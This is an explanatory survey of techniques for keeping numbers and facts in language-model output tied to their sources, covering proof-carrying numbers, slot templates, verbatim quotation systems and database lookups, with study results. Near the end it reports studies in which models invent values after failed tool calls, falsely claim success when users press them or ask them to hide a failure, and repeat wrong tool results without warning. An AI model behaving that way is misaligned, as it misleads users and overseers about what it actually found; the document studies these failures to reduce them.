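The proof is short because the software has only one way to assign the label. It finds an entry, compares the values, and writes "verified" if they match. The fail-closed theorem covers the remaining cases. Because "unverified" is the default, a number stays unverified if it has no tag, if its tag names a nonexistent entry, or if its value does not match the entry's.

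Neither theorem depends on how good the model is. A weak model may produce many warnings, but it can't produce a verified number that matches no entry. If every match under $\Pi_1$ is also a match under $\Pi_2$, then switching from $\Pi_2$ to the stricter $\Pi_1$ can only remove verified labels.

Solatorio also proves that a model cannot get the label by typing a tick or the word "verified", since the renderer computes the label from the data alone. A typed tick might still fool the reader unless the interface removes it or gives real badges a form that the model cannot imitate.

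The guarantee also depends on readers knowing what a missing mark means. The World Bank tells users on its data blog that a tick means a number satisfied the policy, a warning sign means it deviated from the data, and an unmarked number needs caution. Solatorio warns that people may take a badge on a number as approval of the whole answer, and he left testing how readers respond to the marks to future work. Other developers can use the protocol through the World Bank's public *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* software repository.

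### Missing tags and derived numbers

Both designs need the model to follow the required format. A model using SymGen can type a value where it should have written a field name, and a model using Proof-Carrying Numbers can leave out the tag. Solatorio lists this among the main risks. If the model tags few numbers, most of the page remains unmarked and the system looks unreliable, even if every number is correct. He reports that early experiments with prompting and light training gave "reasonable recall", but provides no figure. This is a large gap because the theorems don't establish how many numbers will get a badge.

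One solution is to hide the value from the model. In a design that Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe, software handles a university's application fee of CHF 250 as follows:

1. It tells the model that the sentence is about the application fee, but not how much the fee is.
2. The model returns the words that should come before the amount and the words that should come after it.
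3. The software rejects the wording if it contains any digit.
4. Otherwise, it puts "CHF 250" between the two pieces of text.

The model can't miscopy a fee it has never seen, and it can't add a second figure in digits. It could still write "two hundred francs" or "half the usual fee", because the rule covers only the characters 0 to 9. Hiding the values also prevents the model from comparing them. If it can't see 41 and 38, it has no basis for choosing "fell", so software has to make that comparison and pass on the result.

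Handschuh and colleagues have not measured this version, but they report figures for a weaker one from a hackathon. A program for civil-protection alerts let the model see the facts, gave it slots to fill, and checked the result. Used this way, a small model of 8 billion parameters reproduced all the facts and the official hazard term word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when it translated freely. A model with 70 billion parameters did so in 98% with slots and 71% when translating freely, so with slots the small model did as well as the large one.

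Hidden values also bring back the problem of fitting the grammar to the value. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), the model writes placeholders into German medical notes, and the renderer replaces them with invented personal details in the right grammatical form. For example, it changes the surname "Fehling" to "Fehlings" where the sentence needs a genitive. The renderer also records the exact start and end positions of each detail it inserts.

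Proof-Carrying Numbers also doesn't cover numbers calculated from stored values. If the model writes that the clinic's wait fell by 8%, the number stays bare because no entry contains that 8, although it follows from 41 and 37.6. Such numbers are common. *TableTale* (2026) classifies the ways in which scientific papers refer to their own tables. Values taken from a single cell made up 17.4% of the references, and values calculated from several cells made up 13.4%. A check limited to stored values would miss more than two in five of the numbers in these two groups.

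Solatorio proposes extending the protocol to ratios and totals, which software would recompute from the entries. The evidence for doing this arithmetic in software is strong, at least for small models. In the tests of *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system for answering financial questions, Mistral-7B got 29% of calculations right. The newer Ministral 3 8B got 72% right, but every wrong answer about a change was missing its minus sign, so a fall of 11.30 was given as a rise. *FinVeriQA* uses code to compute every number it displays.

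### The right value in the wrong sentence

Suppose the model writes the following about the clinic, with a tag that links the 41 to entry w24:

> In 2025, the clinic's average wait was 41 days.

The verifier looks up w24, finds 41, and marks the number as verified, even under the exact policy. But 41 days was the average for 2024, so the sentence is false.

The soundness theorem still holds, since it guarantees that some entry matches the number, and w24 does. The comparison $R(t, c; \Pi)$ takes the token, the entry and the policy as inputs, but not the sentence. The verifier therefore never compares the entry's year, 2024, with the "2025" that the model typed. SymGen fails in the same way if the model writes [wait_2024] in a sentence about 2025.

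Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write that incorrect text around accurate references can lead to "verifiable but incorrect generations". Solatorio guarantees only that a number matches its source. His guarantee doesn't cover reasoning, statements without numbers, or whether the source itself is correct.

People who check financial texts encounter this failure. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), an investment practitioner compared AI-written memos with their sources. Recurring errors included figures taken from a neighbouring row of the right table, and operating cash flow used in place of free cash flow, which is a different measure. The practitioner did not count how often each error occurred.

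Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, deliberately provoked the failure by asking models about Indian mutual funds and supplying a single record with a vague field name, whose figure did not answer the question. In one case, they asked how much new money had flowed into a category of funds, and the record gave "growth" as 84,955. That figure was the change in the funds' total assets, which includes market gains. GPT-4.1 reported the inflow as 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), but the actual inflow was 29,329 crore.

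Three models were wrong in 96 of 126 such answers. When they received every candidate figure with a clear label, they were wrong only 7 times. Yadav and colleagues repeated the test with the vague records on five other models, and four were wrong in at least 99 of 126 answers. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 38 and mostly pointed out the problem or asked a question. These rates apply when the data are bad in a particular way and don't measure how often real users encounter this problem.

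Field names matter a great deal in the design of symbolic systems, because the model chooses among fields largely by name. But better names do not always help. Yadav and colleagues gave three small models the same single records with accurate field names. When the record concerned a different company, fund or method from the one in the question, wrong labels fell from 42 to 10 in 54 answers. When the record held a measure closely related to the requested one, wrong labels barely changed, from 59 to 57 in 72 answers. The models took the label from the user's question instead of from the data.

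A check that only compares numbers with the data will pass all these answers. Yadav and colleagues therefore had GPT-6.1 Sol judge them. Given the question and the data, it identified 23 of 44 mislabelled figures. When it also had a dictionary explaining what each field measures, it identified 40. But it rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers, which would be too many for an automatic filter.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, try to prevent the error by fixing whole claims, not just values. Before the model writes anything, their software turns statistical results into a list of permitted claims. Each specifies its source, numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may state it. A renderer prints the numbers and directions, and the model writes short connecting passages. They call this *claim-locked reporting* and compared it with a template system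 in which the model chose the values for the slots and software turned them into text.

One test used clinical trials in which a treatment had significantly raised or lowered some outcome. Human reviewers read 120 reports from each system to see whether the direction was right. Among the reports that stated a clear direction, the results were:

| System | Reports with the direction reversed |
|---|---|
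| Model writes freely | 14 of 117 (12.0%) |
| Model fills slots, software renders them | 17 of 119 (14.3%) |
| Claim-locked reporting | 0 of 116 |

Filling the slots with software did nothing to prevent errors in direction. Claim-locked reporting's error rate of zero is less impressive because the system received the correct direction in its input and only had to preserve it. Still, the other systems received the evidence and got the direction wrong about one time in eight.

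In another of their examples, a correct number can mislead even when the year, measure and direction are right. Fan and colleagues compared brain scans of obese and normal-weight people and found 10,041 connections that differed between the groups. After they adjusted for body mass index, the measure that had defined the groups, only 8 remained. A slot filled with 10,041 would match the data, but the data would not support a sentence that presented those differences as an effect of obesity independent of body mass. Claim-locked reporting puts both numbers in one claim and restricts it to cautious wording.

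Even so, the reports on brain scans averaged 0.75 strongly worded sentences without a qualification, compared with 2.25 for the slot system. The model still writes the connecting text, and instructions about strength do not fully control its wording. The design also needs someone to define the kinds of claim, the entities and the risks for each new field of research, which brings back much of the manual work that SymGen had handed to the model.

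## Answers assembled from exact quotations

Claim-locked reporting works only after someone has sorted the evidence into fields. Most hospital guidelines, patient notes and research papers are plain prose rather than fields, but a system can quote them. Suppose the clinic's annual report contains the sentence "In 2025, the average wait fell to 38 days." Software that copies the whole sentence keeps the number with its year, measure and direction, so the model cannot move the 38 to another year or change "fell" to "worsened" inside the quotation. The model still chooses what to quote, and in most designs it also writes the words around the quotation.

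### Identifiers in place of quotations

A model that quotes a passage normally generates it word by word, like any other text, so it may change something on the way. In 2024 Matt Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, described a way around this. Yeung works at Invetech, which designs medical devices, and his system answers questions from reference documents as follows:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks of about a paragraph and gives each chunk a unique reference.
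2. It retrieves the chunks that bear on the question and passes them to the model with their references.
3. The model writes a short summary in plain English and adds quotations, each with its reference.
4. The software throws away the model's version of each quotation, looks up the reference, and inserts the stored chunk. If no chunk has that reference, the quotation is invalid.
5. The reader sees the stored text in a blue box with a link to the source, and the model's own words on a white background.

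Text in a blue box is always verbatim because it never passes through the model. The model writes the text on white, which can therefore contain errors. In a preliminary test with 60 cases, Yeung found hallucinations outside the box in 12% of cases for an ordinary RAG system and 2% for his own. His system answered 88% of queries, compared with 83% for the ordinary one, a difference of only three cases.

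Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, apply the same idea to single lines. They number the lines of a hospital guideline, the model returns the numbers of the relevant lines, and software prints those lines. They tested this on 96 questions about acute care. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the printed lines contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% when the model copied sentences itself.

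That comparison is less informative than it looks because the model's instructions differed. When asking for line numbers, Ive and colleagues told the model to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include any doubtful ones, but when asking it to copy text, they told it to prefer the minimum. The answers averaged 109 words with line numbers and 45 with copying, so the instructions alone might explain the gap. The one certain benefit of line numbers is that the model cannot miscopy a line.

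### VerbatimRAG and the words around the quotations

VerbatimRAG, an open-source framework from the company KR Labs, lets the model copy text and checks the copy afterwards. After retrieving documents, it has a language model or a smaller trained model extract the spans that answer the question. The code in KR Labs' *verbatim_core API Reference* then tests whether each span that a language model returned occurs in the document. In symbols, a span $s$ passes if the document $D$ has the form

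$$D = a\,s\,b$$

for some stretches of text $a$ and $b$, either of which may be empty. The software drops any span that fails, so a miscopied quotation becomes an omission instead of an error.

The remaining spans go into a response template. The simplest template is fixed and introduces them with a phrase such as "Based on the available documents". In the "contextual" mode, the model writes a new template for each question, with placeholders such as [FACT_1] that software fills with the spans. KR Labs allows the model one introductory sentence, a bold label for each fact, and connecting phrases, and tells it not to invent anything else. For a short list of spans, the prompt for this step contains only the first 100 characters of each, so the model may label a long quotation without seeing its end.

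Even a few framing words around exact quotations can make a false claim. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, print an answer about a patient who had emergency surgery for a ruptured aneurysm, a burst swelling in an artery. The model wrote the introduction "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", which is followed by three sentences from the patient's notes. The third is about the surgical wound, which is healing well apart from a small open area. The quotations are exact, but the introduction presents the wound's healing as a reason for the operation that caused the wound. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that model-written templates can add inaccuracies "at the framing level" and recommend checking the templates in future.

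KR Labs built this system for a contest described in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025). Teams had to answer patients' questions from excerpts of hospital notes, in at most 75 words, and cite the numbered sentences they relied on. The organisers averaged two scores, one for citing the right sentences and one for similarity to a reference text. KR Labs scored 42.0%, compared with 30.7% for the organisers' baseline, a Llama model that wrote its answers freely and added citations.

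KR Labs' lead over the baseline shrank to half a percentage point, 38.6% against 38.1%, when the organisers reconciled their annotations and compared the answers with ones that clinicians had written. KR Labs' system cited 66% of the essential sentences, twice the baseline's share, but about two thirds of the sentences it cited were not essential. The scores also don't measure pure quotation, because Kovács and colleagues often had to have a model shorten the finished answer, quotations included, to meet the word limit.

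### Choosing what to quote

Exact copying does not prevent selection errors, since a system can copy an irrelevant sentence as faithfully as a relevant one. The 2026 ArchEHR-QA contest therefore scores the choice of supporting sentences as a separate subtask, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026).

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) measured selection on its own. They used VerbatimRAG to index about 114,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, a public library of research on language processing. Their test set paired each of 20 artificial search queries with its top five passages, for a total of 100 pairs. Annotators judged 47 of the passages relevant and marked 78 spans in them.

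Recski and colleagues scored each extractor by the words it picked. Precision, $P$, is the share of the extracted words that the annotators had marked, and recall, $R$, is the share of the marked words that the extractor found. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model, 150 million parameters | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
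| GLM-5, the best language model tested | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select broadly | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The small model had the highest F1, but it still missed more than half of the marked words, and about a third of what it extracted was unmarked. Its main advantage was that it often extracted nothing. Of the 100 passages, 53 were irrelevant. The small model returned no text for 60, while Mistral with the broad prompt did so for only 35. One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection (downsampling is discarding some examples to balance a dataset). A retrieved passage contained several dataset sizes but nothing about downsampling. Four extractors quoted from it anyway, and a reader could easily have mistaken one of the quoted figures for the answer.

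Selection was hard for the annotators too, even though they were language-processing researchers. One query asked when a parsing algorithm treats two sequences as equivalent. Several retrieved passages used the right vocabulary, so the annotators had to understand each algorithm to decide whether it was relevant. They marked a single 92-character sentence in one passage of 4,700 characters, and 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another. Recski and colleagues concede that only a specialist in parsing could judge such cases reliably. The difficulty also limited how well they could measure agreement between annotators. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 53.6% and 100% comes from extractor errors and how much from legitimate disagreement.

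Ive and colleagues' study shows the harm that poor selection can do in a hospital. Clinicians rated the line-number answers against those from a second prompt, which had the model copy the smallest safe set of sentences.

| Clinicians' rating of 96 answers | As many relevant lines as possible | Smallest safe set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
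| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

For pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the shorter answer gave the core treatment but left out the accompanying stomach-protecting drug and the follow-up with a cardiologist. Nothing in the answer was false, but a doctor who relied on it would have treated the patient incompletely.

Quoting generously avoids such omissions only when the source is short. On national guidelines that averaged more than 5,000 words, the line-number answers averaged between 223 and 441 words, depending on the model, while the reference answers averaged 28. Clinicians also disagreed about how much was enough. Three of them rated the same 12 answers for completeness and were unanimous on only 6.

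### Short quotations joined by free words

Whole sentences from different sources rarely make a smooth paragraph. Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *SEMQA*, propose *semi-extractive* answers, which quote names, dates and core factual statements and join them with free text. In their format, square brackets enclose each quotation and a number identifies its source. Their example quotes the title of a Christmas song and continues:

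> was originally released by [1 Bing Crosby] in [1 1943]

Schuster and colleagues describe the connecting words as non-factual, but "was originally released by" states how the singer and the song are related. If the model wrote "was written by" instead, the sentence would be false even though all three quotations were still exact, since Crosby recorded the song but did not write it. When the quotations are shorter, the model writes more of the claim itself. When they are single names and dates, the design has the same weakness as filling slots from a database.

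To train and test models, Schuster and colleagues collected 4,009 human-written answers of this kind to 1,376 questions. They scored models by similarity to the human answers, using the geometric mean of one score for the quoted spans and one for the whole text. The best model they trained on these answers reached 78.6 out of 100, while PaLM 2, a large Google model, reached 66.2 with five examples in its prompt. Both models are now old. In a user study, people checked semi-extractive answers more than twice as fast per word as freely written answers with citations, but rated the semi-extractive answers slightly less fluent.

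Models also left facts outside the quotation marks. When asked who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*, PaLM 2 listed actors from several versions but wrote the production years as free text. Software can check that marked spans match the source exactly, but it can't check an unmarked year this way. PaLM 2 also wrote that Kristin Kreuk and Jay Ryan "star in the title roles" of one series, which is true to the source but doesn't specify which of them plays the Beast.

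### True quotations that mislead

Yeung accepts that the model may pick an irrelevant passage. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the method in 2024, adds that it may pick a misleading one, which is harder for a reader to notice. Suppose the clinic's annual report continues after the sentence about waiting times:

> In 2025, the average wait fell to 38 days. This figure leaves out patients who gave up waiting.

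An answer that quotes only the first sentence is exact, and its number, year and direction all match the source. But suppose that 900 patients waited 38 days on average and another 100 gave up after an average of 120 days. The average for all 1,000 is then

$$\frac{900 \times 38 + 100 \times 120}{1000} = 46.2 \text{ days.}$$

The average was 41 days in 2024, and if nobody gave up that year, patients spent longer on the list in 2025. Anyone who reads the quotation without the next sentence would get the opposite impression.

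VerbatimRAG's check cannot detect this, because it only tests whether $s$ occurs in the document, and the qualification is in $b$. The qualification can also be in $a$. For example, the span "the drug is safe in pregnancy" would pass if the document said "There is no evidence that the drug is safe in pregnancy". KR Labs instructs the model to extract complete sentences or paragraphs, which should make such cuts rare, but the matching test does not enforce that instruction.

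Joining two true extracts can also create a false connection. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) discusses a news story about an expedition to remove rubbish from Mount Everest. The story mentions that more than 200 climbers have died trying to reach the top. One summarization program put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so the climbers seemed to have died collecting rubbish.

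Zhang, Wan and Bansal had people check 1,600 summaries of news articles, all made entirely of copied text by 16 programs. They found at least one problem in 30.3%:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A sentence depends on context that is missing | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |
| A word such as "he" or "that" points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
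| Two extracts form a false connection | 1.1% |

Most of these problems confuse readers rather than deceive them. At most 5% of the summaries contained a wrong referent or a false connection, the two problems that Zhang, Wan and Bansal count as unsupported by the source. The programs also predate current language models, which may choose extracts better. Even so, the two programs that picked extracts for their overlap with a human-written summary had the most problems, and taking the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest.

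Longer quotations reduce the danger. Yeung's system displays whole chunks and is designed to split documents where a reader would expect a break, so the clinic's two sentences would probably appear together. But if the clinic had put the exclusion in a footnote ten pages later, the blue box would show a complete paragraph, quoted exactly, that was still misleading. The reader would have to follow the link and find the footnote to learn of the exclusion.

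## Looking up facts while the text is being written

A quotation can only supply a fact that somebody has already put into a sentence. Many figures exist only in databases, and the largest databases are far too big to put in a prompt. A language model can reach them through a *tool*, a program outside the model that it can call while it writes. For the clinic, a lookup works like this:

1. The model reaches a point where it needs the 2025 average and writes a query, such as `average_wait(year=2025)`.
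2. The software that runs the model detects the query and sends it to the database.
3. The database returns 38.
4. The number enters the text, and the model continues writing.

The database settles the value, but the model still decides whether to look something up and what to ask for.

### Inserting the result or retyping it

The fourth step can happen in two ways. Software can insert the 38 directly into the text, as a renderer replaces field names with values. The model then can't alter the number, but it may have written the sentence before the result arrived. If it wrote "the average wait fell to" and the database returns 43, the text describes a rise from 41 days to 43 as a fall.

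Alternatively, software adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the number itself. Most current assistants use tools this way. The model can then fit its wording to the value, but it can also miscopy or ignore the result, which is why Solatorio checks numbers when they are displayed.

Google tried both designs in DataGemma, a 2024 project that connected its open Gemma models to Data Commons. Data Commons is Google's free collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowing When to Ask* that it holds more than 250 billion data points and covers the United States far better than other countries.

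### DataGemma's interleaved queries

In the first design, *Retrieval Interleaved Generation*, the model writes its own number and attaches a question that should retrieve the official one. In simplified form:

> California has about [DC("what was the population of california in 2020?") → "39 million"] people.

The model writes its question in English because it can use words already in its sentence, whereas a formal query would require it to learn the identifiers of millions of variables. To teach the model this format, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, add questions to about 400 answers, then corrected the faulty ones by hand.

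Other software then turns each question into a formal query. It picks the stored variable closest in meaning, finds the place by matching names, and uses fixed text patterns to detect requests such as a ranking or a comparison. It fits these parts into one of a small set of query templates, such as "How many XX in YY". Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that most questions about statistics fall into a few types, although people can ask them in many ways. The software then fetches the value and displays it with its source, next to the model's own number.

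They tested two versions of the model, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, on 101 handwritten queries. Of these, 96 concerned public statistics. The other five, including a request for a haiku, checked that the training had not damaged the model's other abilities. Where Data Commons returned a statistic, evaluators judged both numbers:

| | 7 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
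| Statistics returned | 366 | 114 |
| Retrieved number right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own number right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Retrieved numbers were much more accurate than those the model produced from memory, but about four in ten were still wrong. The errors usually came from the conversion software rather than the database. The software returned a related statistic, often because Data Commons lacked the right one. In about 7% of cases, the model's question did not properly describe the figure it had written.

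The model's number was right and the retrieved number wrong in 2.7% of cases for the smaller model and 7.0% for the larger (the third row minus the fourth). Silently replacing the model's number would have introduced an error in each of these cases. Displaying both numbers avoids this but leaves the reader to choose between them.

Coverage was also poor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that only about 23 to 24% of the model's questions got any response. But their tables list 366 statistics for 793 questions and 114 for 407, which would be 46% and 28%, so the exact rate is unclear. By any of these figures, most questions got no response, mainly because Data Commons did not have the data.

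In one of their sample answers, the model also put inaccurate words around a retrieved number. It wrote that renewables "now provide over 18.71%" of global energy consumption. The database's figure for 2021 was 18.71%, so "over" is wrong, and "now" was three years out of date. The next sentence contains no number, so the model attached no question to it. That sentence names wind as the largest source of renewable energy and leaves out hydropower, which generates far more electricity than wind.

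Independent raters preferred these answers to the untrained model's in 62% of comparisons for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. This is weak evidence of quality, because the training made the models include more statistics and the raters seemed to like statistics.

### Retrieved tables and a median age of 35

DataGemma's second design is a form of RAG. A trained Gemma model breaks the user's query into simple questions, again in a few fixed forms. For a query about which US state has the largest Asian population, it would generate a question about the number of Asian people in each state. Data Commons returns whole tables, and Gemini 1.5 Pro uses them to write the answer, including every number. Gemini's input averaged 38,000 tokens and once reached 348,000, because a single comparison can require figures for every country over many years.

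Gemini copied numbers from these tables almost perfectly. Its inferences from them were much worse:

| | Questions written by 9-billion model | Questions written by 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that matched the table | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
| Inferences that were right | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 |
| Inferences that were wrong | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Inferences that the data did not support | 22.0% | 4.1% |

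In total, 5 of 400 numbers were wrong, and 52 of 205 inferences were wrong or unsupported. Some of the wrong inferences were plain mistakes, such as leaving a country out of a top five. As an example of an unsupported inference, one answer described a large population of young professionals and families when the table gave only a median age of 35.

A median age of 35 means that half the residents are younger than that and half are older. A town with 490 students aged about 20, 20 people aged 35, and 490 pensioners has a median age of 35 but hardly any young professionals or families. The inference might be true of the real place, but the table contained nothing about jobs or households.

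The 99% for tables is not comparable with the 58% for interleaved queries. For tables, evaluators checked whether a number matched the retrieved data, while for interleaved queries they checked whether the retrieved statistic was right for the sentence. A figure copied accurately from the wrong table would pass only the first check.

The table design also had a coverage problem. Only 24 of the 101 answers used statistics from Data Commons when the smaller model wrote the questions, and 29 when the larger one did. Without Data Commons, Gemini gave statistics in only 9% of its answers, and 39% of those figures were accurate.

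### General-purpose models with the same database

The models behind these results are now several generations old, and systems no longer need special training to query Data Commons. In September 2025, Google released a server that makes the collection available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to compare life expectancy, inequality and growth across several countries. The first application was a search tool for health-financing data, built with the ONE Campaign, a charity that works on development in Africa. Google began hosting the server free of charge in February 2026, according to *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026).

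An agent connected to this server reads the results and writes the answer itself, so Google has in effect moved to the second design. Shah presents the server as a way to reduce hallucinations but gives no accuracy figures. Measurements on other databases give some idea of how well newer models find the right value.

In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents for 500 individual figures from company accounts. With tools for searching a financial database, the agents answered between 80.2% and 90.8% correctly, depending on the model and its settings. With web search alone, the range was 19.8% to 70.8%. Kim and Huang work for the company that sells the database, and they drew every question from it, so the answer was always available, which was not the case for DataGemma.

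Of the best agent's 46 errors, 29 came from confusing time periods. In one case, it needed revenue for the financial year that ended in March 2023, so it requested 2023 and received a real figure for the wrong year. The database labels financial years by the calendar year in which they start, so the right label was 2022. Kim and Huang blame the tool's documentation, which did not explain this convention.

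Better descriptions of the data help. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It was fully correct in 27.8% of runs when it had only the question and the dataset's name, and in 51.1% when it also had a description of the dataset's codes and units. Allowing up to three attempts raised the second figure to 76.7%, whether the model saw error messages or the software just sent the same request again.

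Even with three attempts, more than one in five of the programs that ran gave an answer that failed Necula's checks, with no error message. Most of these failures involved the unit or the structure of the answer. Some would only inconvenience a reader, but confusing a percentage with percentage points changes the claim.

Databases also suit some questions better than others. In *Bypassing Document Ingestion (2026)*, a model connected to a financial data server scored 69.7% on questions about company financials but 50% on other topics. For the more qualitative questions, it often made faulty tool calls or answered without using the tools.

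### Reporting what the tool returned

Finding the right value is not enough if the model then writes something else. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested this with 750 tasks in fields such as medicine and law. In each, the tool returned a value that contradicted the one a model had probably memorised, so the answer suggested which of the two the model had used. Three of the 19 models show the range:

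| Model | Reported the result correctly | Did not call the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Grok 4.3 had the highest score, and most of its failures came from not looking the value up. When it called the tool, it reported the result correctly about 98% of the time, close to Gemini's rate with DataGemma's tables. For strong models, then, failing to call the tool is a bigger problem than miscopying the result.

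Whether a model uses a tool's result in its answer may depend on how the result reaches it. Many systems now save long tool outputs to a file and give the model only a preview or a link. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence (2026)* compared agents that received a simulator's full report with agents that received a table of contents and had to open the sections they wanted. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the second group gave it as their answer less often.

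Models also do arithmetic on what they read. *LiveMCP-101 (2025)* gives an example in which an agent looked up a video's views and length and reported about 82,000 views per minute, when the correct figure was 81,833. Most readers would not notice an error of 0.2%. Having software do the division, as the renderer does in SymGen, would prevent the error.

A model can even retrieve a decisive fact and then not apply it. Yadav and colleagues asked an agent how much an investor would receive from selling a fund. The investor lived outside India, so the fund had to withhold tax. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status in all 15 runs, but in 14 it repeated a calculator's figure for residents, which was about 16,500 rupees too high. The researchers had chosen this model because it had failed in earlier trials. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, made no errors in 20 runs across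 this case and a similar one.

### Empty and wrong results

Most of DataGemma's questions got no response, so what a model writes when a lookup fails matters. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. In one example, a bank's system reports success but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". An honest answer would report that the value is unreadable rather than make up a balance such as $4,182.30.

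Across 688 such cases, 14.1% of responses either presented a value that the tool had not supplied or, in a few cases, gave a false reason for withholding it. The model never misreported the result when the tool returned an error message, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87% by requiring the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked. Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a way to declare failure only reduced the rate to 6.5%. But every lookup in the test failed, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra line also makes a model reject good data.

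A model may misreport a tool failure even when it can see the error message, if the user presses for an answer. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in which a tool had plainly failed. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success, and 28.3% contained invented details. Both rates fell to 0.8% when the models had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. In the first three models tested, the false successes were concentrated in tasks where the user demanded a choice or asked the model to hide the failure, and there were almost none with neutral requests.

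A tool that returns a plausible but wrong value is harder to guard against. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from web searches and an arithmetic program. The models repeated the false value in 68.0% of cases for search and 35.5% for arithmetic. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they still repeated it in 56.4% of cases for search and 33.5% for arithmetic. Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value included a warning to the user.

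When two Qwen models repeated a false arithmetic result, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and often contained the correct number.

A model passes Soni's test if it reports the value a tool returns even when that value contradicts the model's memory, but Yang and colleagues count much the same behaviour as a failure. Any design that takes its facts from outside the model needs the behaviour Soni rewards, because the database may be more recent than the model's training. But the model will then usually pass on the database's errors too.

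Instructions can make models a little less likely to repeat false tool results. When Yang and colleagues told six models to investigate conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of false arithmetic results they repeated fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. For search, the share fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

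## Models trained to keep facts outside their weights

When an ordinary model looks something up, what it finds can conflict with what it memorised in training. Some researchers try to prevent this by training a model that never memorises specific facts. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would hold its knowledge of language, and a database or a supplied text would hold the facts. A fact could then be corrected by editing the database or text, with no older version left in the model.

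### Lookups written into the training text

Zhao and colleagues, at Cornell University, first called their design a large memory language model and later a limited memory language model (LMLM). They trained it on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, after adding database lookups to the text:

1. GPT-4o marked up a small set of passages, inserting a lookup before each specific fact. Each lookup names an entity and a relation, followed by the value.
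2. Software discarded the 10% of lookups that a lightly trained model found hardest to predict. GPT-4o could read ahead, so some of its queries relied on information that a model writing from left to right would not have yet.
3. Llama 3.1 8B learned from the remaining examples and marked up the rest of the text.
4. The lookups became a database of 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities.

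With brackets in place of the special markers, an annotated sentence looks like this:

> Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The date in brackets is the value that the database returns, and the date after them is the original text. Training normally penalises a model for every token it fails to predict. Zhao and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

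where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains every position except those of the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup.

The model therefore gets no penalty for failing to predict the bracketed date. It can be penalised for the second date, but it can copy that one from the bracket. Suppose it would give the right date a probability of 1% from memory and 99% with the bracket in its context. The bracket reduces the penalty from $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$, so memorising the date as well would barely reduce it further.

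During generation, the model writes the entity and the relation, and software returns the value of the most similar triple, or "unknown" if none is similar enough. The model, rather than a renderer, then copies the value into the sentence, so training makes an accurate copy likely but does not guarantee it.

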